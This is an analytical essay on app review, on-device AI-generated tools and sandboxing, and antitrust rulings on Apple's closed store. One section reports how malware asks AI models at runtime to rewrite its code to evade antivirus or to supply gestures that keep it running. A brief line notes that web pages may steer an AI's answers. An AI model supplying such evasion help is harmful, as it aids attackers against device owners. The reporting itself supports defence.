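This should reduce clutter, and the threat of losing membership gives people a reason not to let an agent submit 50 timers. The rule is a poor security control, because originality has little to do with safety. Apple could reject a plain budget app with a properly protected database and approve an unusual one that exposes everybody's bank statements. Apple removed only 418 apps for spam in 2025, so it seems to enforce the rule mostly by rejecting submissions.

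AI also makes the rule harder to apply fairly. Two people who ask the same model for a budget app may get similar code and screens without copying anyone, and could look like one spammer with two accounts. A real spammer can have the model rewrite each copy to look different. Some developers already say that Apple has wrongly accused them. One studio's games were flagged as spam or copies because of generic mechanics or visual style. In *Unexpected 4.3 (Spam) rejection for an fully original application*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a VPN app insists that it is unique and that Apple has given no genuine reason for rejecting it. Apple replied by recommending that the developer book an appointment, and an outsider can't tell who is right.

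### Charging for reviews

In November 2026, Shoemaker predicted that Apple would start charging for App Review. He imagines that the first submission would stay free and each app would get a limited number of free updates a year, probably four. Developers could pay for more updates or for a faster review. Apple hasn't announced anything like this, but Shoemaker says his team more than once discussed charging for reviews when he ran App Review.

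Charging for submissions would make mass submission less attractive. Apple's membership fee is the same for one app as for 100, so an agent's next submission currently costs its owner little beyond computing. But limiting free updates would be a mistake, because a careless developer whose budget app leaks data needs to release a fix quickly and might delay it if the year's free updates had run out. Kevin Grant, a developer who commented on Tsai's blog, pointed out that he gives his updates away, so he would lose money on every one.

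It would make more sense to charge for new apps after the first few each year, and for resubmitting an app without fixing the fault Apple identified. Security fixes could stay free. This wouldn't do much about organised criminals, who can treat a fee as a business expense, but it would give reviewers more time to look for them.

### Priority for known developers

Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, argues that Apple wastes its reviewers' time on developers it already knows. Checking bug fixes for apps that have been in the store for years leaves reviewers less time to catch apps like the fake version of the password manager LastPass that Apple approved in 2024. Friedman suggests a programme for trusted developers. He also notes that Apple promised in 2020 not to hold up bug fixes over guideline violations, except for legal issues, but says developers' complaints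 suggest it hasn't kept the promise.

The numbers partly support him. If about four fifths of submissions are updates, and Apple rejects only about one in nine of those, lighter checks on established developers could save a lot of work. Apple has already moved updates up the queue, but that changes the order of the work without reducing it.

Commenters on Tsai's blog objected that the programme would "pull the ladder up", since small developers might never qualify, and that Apple would probably run it badly, because it can't even remove scams from its own list of top-grossing apps. Shutting out small developers is a real danger when so many developers are new. Apple could reduce that danger by publishing the criteria and basing them on a clean record over a year or two, with no minimum for revenue or downloads.

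The programme would also create a security risk, because a trusted account would be worth stealing or buying. A good record doesn't protect a developer from infected tools. The XcodeGhost malware got into apps from some of the best-known developers in China, and lighter checks would have made it even easier to spread.

Apple could limit this risk by scanning every update automatically and fully reviewing any that asks for a new permission or contacts a new server. It could also review a random tenth of the rest, so that no developer could count on avoiding review. If half of all updates come from trusted developers, and few of those updates need a full review apart from the random sample, Apple would save roughly 136,000 human reviews a week, more than a third of its current total, and could use the time to review new apps.

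## Software generated on the device for its own user

App Review only covers apps that their makers want to distribute. People who want a tool only for themselves have no reason to submit it, and since the autumn of 2026 both Apple and Google have offered to generate small tools for them. No store checks these tools. The generator, the operating system and the user's decisions about access limit what they can do.

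The AI model may run on the user's device or on a remote server. Apple, for example, runs some of its models on its own servers. Either way, the finished tool goes straight to the person who asked for it, so nobody else has a chance to inspect it first.

### Shortcuts made from existing actions

Apple's Shortcuts app automates tasks on iPhones, iPads and Macs. A shortcut is a list of actions, such as finding the user's location and sending a message, that the device carries out in order. Apple (2026) announced in June that people would be able to describe a task and have the app assemble the actions. The feature arrived with iOS 27 in September.

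MacRumors' *iOS 27 Makes the Shortcuts App Much Less Intimidating* describes how a user can create a shortcut by typing a request. The AI chooses the actions and any trigger, such as a time of day or an incoming notification, and the app then lists every action. The user can test the shortcut, describe a change or edit the list by hand. A shortcut can now also store data, so it could keep a running total of a household's spending.

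The AI can choose and arrange actions that Apple or an app's developer has already written, and fill in their details, but it can't invent a new kind of action. This makes a generated shortcut much easier to control than generated code. If the spending total stays on the phone, the shortcut also has no online database that its maker could leave open to strangers.

Actions that are harmless on their own can still do harm when a shortcut combines them. The new actions in iOS 27 include reading what is on the screen, messaging a group and deleting photos. A shortcut that reads the screen and messages a group could send someone's bank balance to the wrong people. A shortcut generated from a misreading of "clear out my old receipts" could delete the wrong album.

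iGeeksBlog's *Apple Intelligence can build Shortcuts for you in iOS 27* (2026) argues that users need to see the steps before they trust a shortcut. The list of actions helps with this, because most people can understand "delete photos" even if they can't read code. Apple also has its AI summarise each shortcut, according to Matthew Cassinelli's *What’s New in Shortcuts in iOS 27 Beta 5*. The list is probably a better check, since an AI summary could repeat the misunderstanding that produced the wrong shortcut.

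Two of the available actions are much less predictable than the rest. One runs JavaScript on a web page and can read everything on it. Apple's *Advanced Privacy and security settings in Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* refers to the "inherent risk" of automation, and Apple makes users turn on extra settings before they run such shortcuts. The other sends a question to an AI model, which can now search the web. The model's answer may differ each time, and a malicious web page might influence it. If the next action sends that answer to somebody, the user can't tell from the list of actions what the message will contain.

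Each shortcut has its own permissions. According to MacStories' *Shortcuts Settings, Privacy, and Sharing*, users have been able since iOS 15 to see which apps and kinds of data a shortcut has requested access to, withdraw that access, or allow it only once. Separate permissions are safer than running generated apps inside an AI app builder, where they may all share the builder's permissions.

### Google's widgets and Apple's browser extensions

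Google's equivalent, Create My Widget, makes small panels for the home screen. It launched on Googlebook laptops in October 2026 and began to reach Pixel 10 and Pixel 11 phones in November. *I built these 5 widgets with Create My Widget* (Snyder, 2026) describes using it to follow sports scores, flights and share prices.

A widget can also show personal information if the user connects Google's email, calendar and document services. *Google reveals who can use Pixel’s Create My Widget* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the user has to tap "Allow" before a widget can get data from the device or an app. Google limits the feature to adults in five countries and tells users to check the results for accuracy.

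A widget that mostly displays information can do less damage than a shortcut that sends messages or deletes files, but it can still mislead people. If a budget widget leaves out one bank account, for example, the user may overspend. Samsung seems to be working on a similar widget generator, but it was not expected until early 2027, according to Android Authority's *One UI 9.5 leak reveals Samsung's answer to Google's Create My Widget* (2026).

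Apple's other generator goes further than either of these because it writes new code. It makes Safari extensions, small programs that change how web pages look or behave. MacRumors' *iOS 27* lists some of Apple's suggestions, such as creating a citation for the current page or turning its text into pirate speak. Dignited's *Safari in iOS 27 can build you a custom browser extension* notes that extensions can also capture what is on a page, click buttons and extract data. An extension could therefore, in principle, read the transactions on a bank's website and add them up.

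According to Apple's *Create web extensions for Safari* (2026), outside developers must package a Safari extension inside an app and submit it for review. To test an extension without a verified signature on a Mac, they must turn on Safari's developer features and allow unsigned extensions. Someone who generates an extension in Safari can skip all of these steps.

Stefan Van Damme, who has developed browser extensions for more than 18 years, tried the AI generator for Safari extensions in the first test version of iOS 27. In *My Developer Perspective on AI-Generated Safari Extensions* (2026), he reports that he couldn't view or export the code, share the extension with anyone, or connect it to outside services. Apple may have changed some of this before release.

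The ban on sharing is sensible because it prevents a bad extension from spreading to other people, although Safari still copies generated extensions to all of the user's other devices. The limit on outside services may also make it harder for an extension to send out what it reads, but this depends on whether Safari also blocks ordinary connections to other servers.

Hiding the code is harder to defend. In November, Intriago (2026), in *Create Safari Extensions in Seconds*, used the released version to make a "Cookie Rejector" meant to block cookies on every site. It had no visible effect, so a user couldn't tell from the screen whether it was rejecting cookies, accepting them or doing nothing.

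Safari extensions normally need the user's permission to read or change a page, and the user chooses which sites they can access. Apple presumably applies the same rules to generated extensions. Intriago's step-by-step guide doesn't mention a permission request, but the request may appear only when the extension first needs access to a particular site.

### How a browser confines a generated web app

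A web page has much less access than an extension. Each page has an origin, made up of its protocol (such as HTTPS), host name and port number. A script from one origin generally can't read pages or stored data from another. A budget app at its own web address therefore can't read a bank's website open in another tab, even if the user is logged in there.

The browser also runs the page's code in a restricted process that can't search the computer's files, so the user has to select a bank statement to import it. The browser asks for separate permission before giving the page access to the camera or location. Since Safari 26, iPhone users have been able to turn any site into a web app, according to WebKit, the team behind Safari's browser engine. A generated page can therefore look much like an installed app while still running under the browser's restrictions.

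These protections partly depend on how the AI app builder hosts its customers' apps. If it puts every app at the same origin, the browser treats them as one site, and one customer's app may be able to read what another has stored in the same browser. The builder can prevent this by giving each app its own subdomain.

The browser also can't protect a statement after the user uploads it. Extensions create another gap because they can work across many origins. A generated extension with permission to read every site could see the bank's page, which a generated web app could not.

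### When an AI agent runs its own code

People give AI agents on personal computers far more freedom. Unless restricted, a script an agent writes can usually do whatever the user's account can, including changing files and contacting any server.

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, but the agent's maker designs those requests and the user can often turn them off. The requests may also be hard to understand, since someone who can't program can't easily judge a line of code that searches several folders and uploads the results.

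The operating system provides some protection. For example, macOS requires the user's permission before a program opens certain personal folders. But the permission often belongs to the agent or the terminal program it uses, so a user who allows access for one script may also have allowed it for later ones. A separate account or a virtual machine with copies of only the necessary files would be much safer, but few people who just want a budget script will set one up.

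| What the user generates | What takes the place of review | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Existing actions, a readable list and permissions for each shortcut | Actions that are harmless alone may combine badly |
| Pixel widget | A limited format and permission to use personal data | The widget may show wrong or private information |
| Safari extension | Browser limits and access to chosen sites | Hidden code may misuse a page it can read |
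| Web app | The browser's sandbox | The app's server may expose data the user has uploaded |
| Script from an AI agent | The agent's own requests and any sandbox the user has set up | The script may delete or send anything the account can reach |

### Malware that asks an AI model for help

Criminals can also generate code after their program has reached a device. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. One program, PROMPTFLUX, sends Google's Gemini model an hourly request to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A Russia-linked group used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, which requests commands for collecting files from a device by querying open models hosted online.

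Google reported more cases in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), some malware now sends Gemini requests for source code while running.

The security company ESET found an Android example, PromptSpy, that same month. It lets criminals watch and control a victim's phone and can record the screen lock code. SecurityWeek's *PromptSpy Android Malware Abuses Gemini AI at Runtime for Persistence* explains that the malware sends Gemini a description of the buttons and other items on the screen. Gemini replies with the gestures that will keep the malware in the list of recent apps, where it is harder to close.

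Older malware often relied on fixed screen positions, which fail when a phone maker moves a button. The Next Web's *When malware learns to think* describes how malware can get around this problem by asking a model. ESET researcher Lukáš Štefanko told Computer Weekly that AI played only a minor role in the Android malware PromptSpy but could let criminals attack almost any Android device. PromptSpy mainly targeted people in Argentina, according to the OECD's *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026).

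Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* describes the program of that name as the second piece of AI-powered malware ESET has discovered, after PromptLock in August 2025. PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, so it isn't evidence of criminal use. The other cases show that criminals are trying this technique, but not that it has replaced ordinary malware, which is cheaper to run and keeps working when an AI company closes an account.

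This is partly an old problem for app review, because malware could already download harmful code after approval, as one of the notarized Mac apps did. But an AI model can produce different code for each victim, so finding one copy may not help a scanner recognise the next. The malware may also contact the same AI service as thousands of legitimate apps. Apple now supports connections to AI services, and *What's new in iOS 27* tells developers that their apps can work with models such as Claude and Gemini and switch models, tools and instructions during use.

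Checks before release can still find some of this malware. A scanner can look for the stored prompt, or for code that runs whatever a model sends back. PromptSpy's spying features were also part of the program, so a scanner could look for those as well as the request to Gemini. If the malware uses a commercial model, the AI company can refuse the request or cancel the account, which may stop malware that a store has missed. It can't do this when criminals run an open model themselves.

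### The case for limiting what a program can do

Permissions and sandboxes work even if nobody has seen the code. PromptSpy needs to read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Android normally lets an app do this only if the user has turned on the app's accessibility service, a feature meant for tools such as screen readers. Without that access, PromptSpy could not act on Gemini's advice.

The same limits also reduce the harm from honest mistakes. Suppose an AI agent writes a script to total a year of bank statements, which only requires reading one folder and showing a result. If the computer gives the script read-only access to that folder and no internet connection, the script could still get the total wrong, but it can't delete or upload the statements, no matter who wrote the code or how bad it is.

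An operating system can enforce a rule instantly, which also avoids a queue. The user can change the request 20 times without anyone having to approve each version.

The limits work best when they cover combinations of access. Most of the danger comes from a program that can both read private data, such as bank statements, and send data over the internet. Either ability is fairly safe without the other. A platform could therefore grant the budget script either one without asking the user, and ask only when the script requests both. To share totals with a partner, the user could then allow a connection to one server, ideally limited to sending only the totals.

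Google and Apple are building systems that could support tighter limits of this kind. Google is testing AppFunctions, which lets a developer offer specific actions to AI agents, such as sending a message in the Korean chat app KakaoTalk. Apple's App Intents does something similar for Siri and Shortcuts. An agent that can use only an "add an expense" action can do less in a budgeting app than one that can press any button on the screen.

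### Where permissions fail

People get tired of approving things. When Apple added more permission requests to Shortcuts, one user complained in *Shortcuts asking permission to share data before running on iOS 15* (2021) that the requests defeated the whole idea of a shortcut. That is only one person's complaint, but AI agents could make the problem worse. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful request about every 50 days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones.

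Warnings can also be too general to help. *Permissions exposure and message changes*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes a Safari extension whose maker had cut its permissions to the minimum. Safari still warned users that the extension might see passwords and credit card numbers. The warning was accurate, because a web page can contain them. But if people see the same message for harmless and dangerous extensions, it can't help them tell the two apart.

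A more specific warning would help more. For a budget extension, Safari could display "can read your bank's transactions page" and later list the servers the extension has contacted.

Some harmful programs need only permissions that seem reasonable. SparkCat, for example, stole pictures from people who had let it see their photos. Accessibility services are essential for some disabled users, so Google can't simply remove them to stop programs like PromptSpy. Narrower permissions would reduce the damage. A photo app could be given only the pictures a user selects, though this doesn't help if one of them contains a password.

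Sandboxes also have flaws. MacRumors reported in October 2026 that Apple had fixed more than 160 security vulnerabilities in iOS 27.2. Probably only some of them could have helped a program escape its sandbox, but an attacker may need just one. Review adds some protection, because a scanner might recognise code that exploits a known flaw before anyone runs it.

Browsers have run unreviewed scripts from millions of websites for decades, so this objection isn't decisive. Browsers manage reasonably well because their makers fix flaws quickly and send the fixes to everyone. The danger is greater on a phone that no longer gets updates, or on a computer where an agent's scripts run without a sandbox.

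### Whether Apple follows its own rule

Apple blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode under guideline 2.5.2, its rule against downloaded code. A few months later, it gave Safari a feature that writes new code on request to add functions to the browser. Apple doesn't apply its guidelines for outside developers to software built into the operating system, so it hasn't broken its own rules. But it seems to accept a risk in Safari that it has refused in other companies' apps.

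Apple has some good reasons to treat the two differently. It controls both the model that writes the extension and the browser that confines it, so it can fix either quickly. When a user describes an extension, Safari first suggests ones that Apple has already reviewed for the App Store. And if generated extensions still can't be shared, Safari can't become an unreviewed store, as Vibecode might have with its links to other people's apps.

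However, an outside company could also prevent sharing and keep generated code inside a web view. Replit's previews already ran as web pages, which normally have less access than an extension that can work across sites. If Apple accepts a generated extension that can read a user's bank page, it is hard to see why a generated web page inside Replit's app is too dangerous.

Shortcuts is a weaker example of a double standard, because it arranges actions that already exist. Outside developers can do something similar in iOS 27 by letting a model choose among tools they have included in their app. But they can't be sure a reviewer will approve it, since Apple once rejected an app that let people share prompt templates.

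Google seems more consistent. It runs Create My Widget on a framework called RemoteCompose, which it also offers to outside developers through its widget toolkit, though Google's own generator has the advantage of appearing in the Pixel's widget menu. Android users can also install another company's generator from outside Google Play, although Google's new identity rule will make this harder if the company doesn't register.

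Apple could make its position more consistent by adding an exception to guideline 2.5.2 for generated web code. It could require that only the person who made the code can run it, that the code stays in a web sandbox, and that the user can see which data the code reads and where it sends that data. Apple's existing exception for educational apps also requires that users can view and edit all the code. If the new exception included that condition, the version of Safari's generator that Van Damme tested would not meet it.

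## Competition rulings and the security defence of closed app stores

Apple says it must control which apps reach an iPhone to keep users safe. The same control lets Apple charge developers a commission and keep rival stores out, so competition courts and regulators have had to examine the security argument. The strength of that argument depends largely on whether Apple could still check apps if other companies distributed them.

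### Human review in Epic v. Apple

In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to its video game Fortnite, bypassing Apple's 30% commission. Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store, and Epic sued to make Apple allow other stores and direct downloads. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers weighed the security evidence in the *Epic v. Apple order* of September 2021.

Epic and Apple meant different things by security. Epic's expert, Dr Mickens, meant preventing an app from doing things without authorisation or exposing private data. Apple's expert, Dr Rubin, also included protection from scams, pornography, pirated apps and apps that request more access than they need, such as a tic-tac-toe game that requests camera access. The judge considered the narrow and broad meanings separately.

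Mickens argued that the operating system already provides the main protections against malware. Sandboxing, signing and scanning for known malware can all work wherever an app comes from. But the sandbox often leaves the final decision to the user, who can be tricked. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave the example of malware that poses as a dating app, asks for the user's photos and then encrypts them for ransom. Epic didn't explain how an operating system could prevent this.

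A human reviewer may prevent it by checking that an app matches its description and has a good reason for the access it requests. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that distributing apps only through the App Store did reduce malware, mainly because review stops some of these tricks. She found the case for closed distribution even stronger for privacy, fraud and offensive content. Mickens conceded that he hadn't considered scams, and that his opinion of human review might change if he did.

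These findings relied on poor numbers. Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, put its error rate at around 15% in 2015, which the judge called relatively small. At that rate, App Review would make about 57,000 mistakes a week on the 378,000 weekly submissions Apple handled in autumn 2026. Many of those might be trivial, and Apple has since added better automated tools, but 15% isn't obviously small. The judge also relied on a report that 98% of cyberattacks involve social engineering (tricking people). That figure covers all cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how many harmful iPhone apps a reviewer would catch.

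She accepted that Apple had limited ability to stop "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which change their behaviour after review. The nudification network found in 2026 worked this way.

Mickens and Rubin disagreed about whether having several stores would improve app review. Mickens thought that more stores would mean more people looking for problems. Rubin thought each store's reviewers would learn less because they would see fewer apps. Gonzalez Rogers found both effects plausible but had no evidence of which was larger. She noted that a store run by Disney might well be stricter than Apple's, but that criminals would need only one store with lax review.

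### The comparison with the Mac

Epic's best evidence was the Mac. It shares its core software with the iPhone, yet Mac users can install apps from anywhere, and Apple offers to notarize those apps. Epic argued that Apple could do the same on the iPhone.

Federighi replied that the Mac had a malware problem, and that 110 instances of malware had got past its protections in 2020. This figure means little without an iPhone equivalent, which Apple didn't have because it collected malware data only on the Mac. Before the trial, Federighi had testified that he had no data comparing the two. Apple had also consistently described the Mac as safe. Gonzalez Rogers thought Federighi was "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument" and gave this part of his testimony little weight.

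The judge also cited an early Apple document about the iPhone's design, which stated that signing "does not imply a specific distribution method" and left open whether developers could distribute signed apps themselves. Federighi confirmed that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere. Apple objected that such review might not scale, but it already reviewed every app in its store, so she saw this as a question of how many reviewers Apple was willing to pay for. She found that other models were "readily achievable", even if nobody was using them yet.

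Epic still lost on this point, and lost again on appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023). Once Apple had shown that its restrictions had a real benefit, American antitrust law required Epic to prove that a much less restrictive alternative would be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more.

The appeals court considered two versions of Epic's proposal. It rejected the first, Mac-style notarization, because automated scans can't do what human reviewers do. The second added human review by Apple. The court said this version would clearly be as effective for security, since it would include everything Apple already did, but Epic hadn't explained how Apple would be paid for the technology developers use. When the trial judge asked, Epic said that "Apple can charge" and that it expected Apple to find a way.

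Apple's victory therefore gives only limited support to its security argument. The courts accepted that human review protects people, but they didn't find that Apple must run the only store to review apps. Epic's proposed alternative with human review failed because of the payment question. In *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space*, the American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger competition law, criticised the court for setting such a demanding test and rejecting an alternative based on a system Apple already used.

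The Ninth Circuit also thought closed distribution gave people a choice, because anyone who preferred an open system could buy an Android phone. This is a reasonable point about buyers, but that choice helps developers less because they can't reach iPhone owners through an Android store. World Commerce Review's *Entry and competition in mobile app stores* describes a sole app store as a bottleneck because most people use only one kind of phone.

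The remaining part of the case is about money. The trial judge had ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways of paying, and later held it in contempt over how it complied. According to *U.S. government urges Supreme Court to reverse Apple contempt ruling* (Mendes, 2026), the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, and the US government has urged the Court to reverse at least part of the contempt ruling. The questions in Apple's *Cert Petition and Appendix* (2026) concern the rules for contempt and how widely a court's order can apply, so the Court is unlikely to say much about security.

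### The EU's test: "strictly necessary and proportionate"

The EU's Digital Markets Act reverses the burden of proof. Article 6(4) requires a designated gatekeeper to let people install and use apps and app stores from other companies. The gatekeeper may still take security measures, but it has to justify them as "strictly necessary and proportionate". A measure meets that test only if no milder one would work as well and it doesn't do too much harm for the protection it provides.

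The article lets a gatekeeper stop outside apps from endangering the integrity of the device or its operating system. It also lets the gatekeeper offer settings that help users protect their own security, as long as they are off by default. Neither provision gives Apple an obvious basis for banning an app from other stores because it is tasteless or too similar to existing apps.

Apple began allowing other app stores on iPhones in the EU in 2024, but it required every app to pass notarization. The iPhone process is stricter than the Mac's because it includes some human review. MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024) reports that Apple planned to check whether apps worked properly, had accurate descriptions and stated costs, and were free of malware and "egregious fraud".

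According to Apple's *Submit for Notarization*, a developer who wants to distribute an app only through other stores or a website can request a review under the notarization rules, a subset of the App Store's guidelines. An app that passes the full App Review can be distributed by any of these routes. The notarization rules leave out Apple's bans on pornography and mean-spirited content, and its requirement that apps filter what users post. They keep the rules on data security, hidden features and misleading descriptions. If a developer markets an app deceptively, Apple can block people from installing it through other stores and close the developer's account.

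This is close to the system that Epic failed to spell out in the American case. Apple reviews the app, someone else distributes it, and Apple can still withdraw approval. Apple applies fewer rules, though, than in the model that the Ninth Circuit called equally effective.

Critics disagree about whether the EU system leaves Apple too much power or too little. ARTICLE 19's *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) argues that Apple's control over apps and stores is neither strictly necessary nor proportionate, and that it hurts both developers and users. ARTICLE 19 campaigns for free expression, so it has reason to worry about one company deciding which apps people can install. In *Cybersecurity at Risk*, the think tank ECIPE argues that the EU should let platforms block links to unvetted outside sites, and should exempt them from penalties when a restriction addresses an imminent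 threat supported by evidence. The exemption seems sensible for a short emergency, but it wouldn't justify a permanent rule for every app.

### The August 2026 settlement

Apple announced new EU terms on 18 August 2026 and said they resolved its disagreements with the European Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. The terms took effect on 1 October. Apple now charges a 5% commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside the App Store. Inside the store, the standard rate is 26% with Apple's payment system, 20% with another payment system in the app, and 15% if the app links to an outside purchase, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026).

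The 5% commission replaces a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. Under the old fee, a free app with three million such installations in a year would have owed €1 million even if it earned nothing. It now owes nothing unless it sells digital goods, and it would need €20 million in sales to owe €1 million. The change therefore matters most to popular apps that earn little per user. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the alternative store Aptoide, told Xinhua the change could make competition fairer between developers with different business models.

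Apple also made more companies eligible to run a marketplace or distribute apps from their own websites, but it kept notarization. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, welcomed the simpler terms and slightly lower fees but thought the EU had been "tricked or surrendered". One commenter he quotes argued that a developer should be able to reach iPhone users without any contract with Apple. Another asked why people can run any program on a Mac, after some warnings, but not on a phone.

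Lovejoy (2026) concluded in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* that the fight appeared to be over. However, the Commission said it would monitor how Apple applied the new terms, and its welcoming them did not amount to a ruling that every notarization rule is strictly necessary. The €500 million fine it imposed on Apple in April 2025 didn't test the security argument either, because it was for stopping developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere.

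### Japan and Australia

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act, which took full effect in December 2025, also allows some restrictions for security. Unlike Article 6(4), it names the protection of children as a possible reason for restrictions. As in the EU, Apple permits alternative marketplaces in Japan and notarizes their apps. Apple also lets developers in the EU distribute apps from their own websites, but its guidelines of April 2026 don't mention this option for Japan.

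Australia may go further. Epic sued Apple there as well, and Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court ruled in 2025 that Apple had misused its market power. He found that significant parts of the iPhone's security could be "agnostic to app distribution channel", according to MLex's *Judgment released in Epic Games' Australian antitrust case against Apple* (2025). Mickens had made a similar argument in California. Startup Daily's *Google and Apple just had an Epic beating in legal action* reports that Beach didn't think security outweighed the likely harm to competition from Apple's ban on sideloading. He also cited the EU's law to support the view that opening the iPhone was feasible, according to 9to5Mac.

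The Federal Court of Australia's *Epic Games Inc v Apple Inc (No 2)* (2026), a judgment dated 22 October, requires Apple to allow other app stores and direct downloads from the web. Apple may still require apps to pass an automated scan for "genuine security and/or privacy reasons" and to be notarized by Apple or "a suitably qualified third party", according to Information Age's *Apple ordered to allow third-party app stores in Australia* (2026). Apple can't charge fees on purchases made in other companies' stores.

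Most of the changes are due on 1 March 2027, though Apple can ask for an extension to 3 May, according to Telecompaper's *Apple ordered to open iOS to rival app stores in Australia*. Apple says it will appeal and ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. It objects that other courts have rejected Beach's definition of the market.

| Place | Routes outside the App Store | Required check | Status in December 2026 |
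|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None for ordinary users | App Review | Appeals court upheld Apple's restrictions in 2023 |
| European Union | Other marketplaces and websites | Notarization by Apple | In force, with new fees since October |
| Japan | Other marketplaces | Notarization by Apple | In force |
| Australia | Other marketplaces and websites | Automated scan, and notarization by Apple or a qualified third party | Due in March 2027, subject to Apple's appeal |

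The Australian order, as Information Age describes it, doesn't mention human review, which the American courts considered the most valuable part of Apple's checks. An automated scan probably wouldn't recognise Federighi's fake dating app, because real dating apps also ask for photos. A marketplace could add human reviewers voluntarily, but a careless one might not.

If other companies could notarize apps, developers would no longer depend entirely on Apple's judgement. This could also recreate a problem from Windows, where dozens of authorities sell signing certificates and criminals have repeatedly obtained them. Much would depend on who decides which companies qualify as notarizers, and how quickly they can disqualify one that keeps approving malware.

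### An AI app builder in another store

Replit, Vibecode and Anything couldn't have escaped their dispute with Apple by moving to an EU marketplace, because guideline 2.5.2, the rule against downloading code that changes what an app does, also applies there. Apple's guidelines use the label "ASR & NR" for rules that cover notarized apps as well as the App Store. In the copy from April 2026, in the middle of the dispute, both guideline 2.5.2 and its exception for educational apps have this label.

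ConductAtlas found that by June Apple had replaced the guidelines' references to the EU and Japan with "some markets and certain platforms". The broader wording will make it easier for Apple to extend the same system to Australia. But if outside notarizers there can set their own rules, an AI app builder might find one that allows previews. The word "genuine" in the order could also help the builder argue that Apple's ban isn't really about security.

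No court or regulator seems to have tested guideline 2.5.2 against Article 6(4). Apple's best argument is that notarization is worthless without the guideline. If a notarized app can load any new features the next day, the reviewer never checked those features. Apple would probably have to inspect the app's servers continually to get the same protection, and a dishonest developer could still deceive its inspectors. Downloaded code might also exploit a flaw in the sandbox, and Article 6(4) allows Apple to protect the operating system from that. Apple also cannot fully rely on other stores to watch for this, since some will be less careful than others.

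An AI app builder could reply that the rule is far broader than this argument requires. An iPhone already stops ordinary apps from creating new machine code, so guideline 2.5.2 mostly affects scripts that run inside the app's sandbox. A bad script can misuse whatever the app has access to, but that usually endangers the user's data more than the operating system. Article 6(4) treats these two dangers differently, and protects users' own security only through optional settings. Apple also allows unreviewed web scripts and generated extensions in Safari, and a complete ban is hard to defend as strictly necessary when Apple manages the same risk there with milder measures.

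The builder has the better argument on web previews, because an exception for private previews that stay in a web view would add little danger to the operating system. Apple's argument is stronger when a builder runs generated code with access to the phone's own functions, and stronger still if users can send those apps to strangers. The present version of guideline 2.5.2 probably bans too much to pass the EU's test, but a narrower version would probably pass.

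A regulator might still side with Apple because a simple ban is easier to enforce. Apple can detect a tool for loading scripts much more reliably than it can predict what a developer will load with it. But Apple's convenience isn't enough if the rule has to be strictly necessary. Apple would need to show that the narrower rule had failed, or that enforcing it would be an unreasonable burden.

### Harm in alternative marketplaces since 2024

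Since Apple opened the iPhone to alternative marketplaces in the EU, there seems to be little public evidence on whether its warnings were right. No malware outbreak comparable to XcodeGhost appears to have come from one of these marketplaces, but there also doesn't seem to be a published rate of harmful apps in them or a count of the people those apps have affected.

This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that Apple's warnings were wrong. Apple still checks every app, so the EU has tested open distribution with Apple's review still in place. The marketplaces may have few users, which would make them a poor target for criminals, and security researchers may pay them less attention than the App Store. At the time of the American trial, Apple had no tool for collecting malware data from iPhones. World Commerce Review adds that no regulator seems to evaluate the security of the big companies'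 app stores.

The change in permitted content is clearer. Pornographic apps can pass notarization because the ban on them applies only in the App Store. This doesn't harm an adult who chooses such an app, but a child might find one more easily than before. That is a reason to have good parental controls in every store, but it has little to do with protecting the phone from malware.

Evidence from Android isn't a good substitute. World Commerce Review cites the antivirus company Kaspersky's figure of 600 million malware downloads on Android in 2023. Those downloads came from Google's own store, so the figure can't show how much malware alternative stores add. Gonzalez Rogers also declined to decide whether Android was less secure than the iPhone. Differences in signing and sandboxing could affect malware rates too, so she couldn't attribute any gap to distribution alone.

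The Commission could test this fairly cheaply by hiring researchers to install 500 randomly chosen apps from EU marketplaces and examine them over several months. If none were harmful, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.6%, assuming their tests could recognise harmful apps. For comparison, 0.6% of the distinct files from Google Play in the 2019 study were unwanted. Testing a similar sample from the App Store at the same time would show whether the marketplaces are riskier.

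### The cost of checking and the cost of a single store

Developers lose money and time to gatekeeping, but opening the iPhone to other stores removes only some of these burdens. The EU is now a partial comparison because Apple still checks apps there but is no longer the only distributor.

| Cost to a developer | App Store in the EU | Another EU store or website |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's commission on digital sales | 15% to 26% at standard rates | 5% |
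| Waiting for Apple's approval | Yes | Yes, through notarization |
| Ban on downloaded features | Yes | Yes |
| Apple's rules on pornography and taste | Yes | Mostly no |
| Dependence on Apple's approval | Yes | Yes |

Most of Apple's commission is a charge for access to the iPhone, and very little of it covers checking apps. Even ten minutes of human review for every submission would cost Apple less than 0.5% of its estimated revenue from in-app purchases. If a budget app sells a €10 subscription through Apple's payment system, Apple takes €2.60, and about one cent of that would cover the review. If the subscription is sold outside Apple's store, Apple takes €0.50, but the developer has to pay someone else to process the payment and perhaps to run an alternative store.

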